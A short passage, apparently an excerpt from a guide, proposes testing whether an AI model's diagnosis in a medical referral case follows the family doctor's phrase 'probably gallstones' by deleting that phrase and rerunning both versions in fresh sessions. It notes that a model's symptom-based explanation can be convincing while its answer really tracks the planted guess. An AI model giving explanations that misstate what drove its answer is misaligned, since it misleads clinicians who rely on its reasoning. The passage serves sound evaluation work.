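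A better test for the specialist with the referral letter is to delete only "probably gallstones" and run both versions several times, each time in a new session. If the model's answer is gallstones nearly every time with the phrase and rarely without it, that answer depends mostly on the family doctor's guess, even if the explanation based on the symptoms is convincing.
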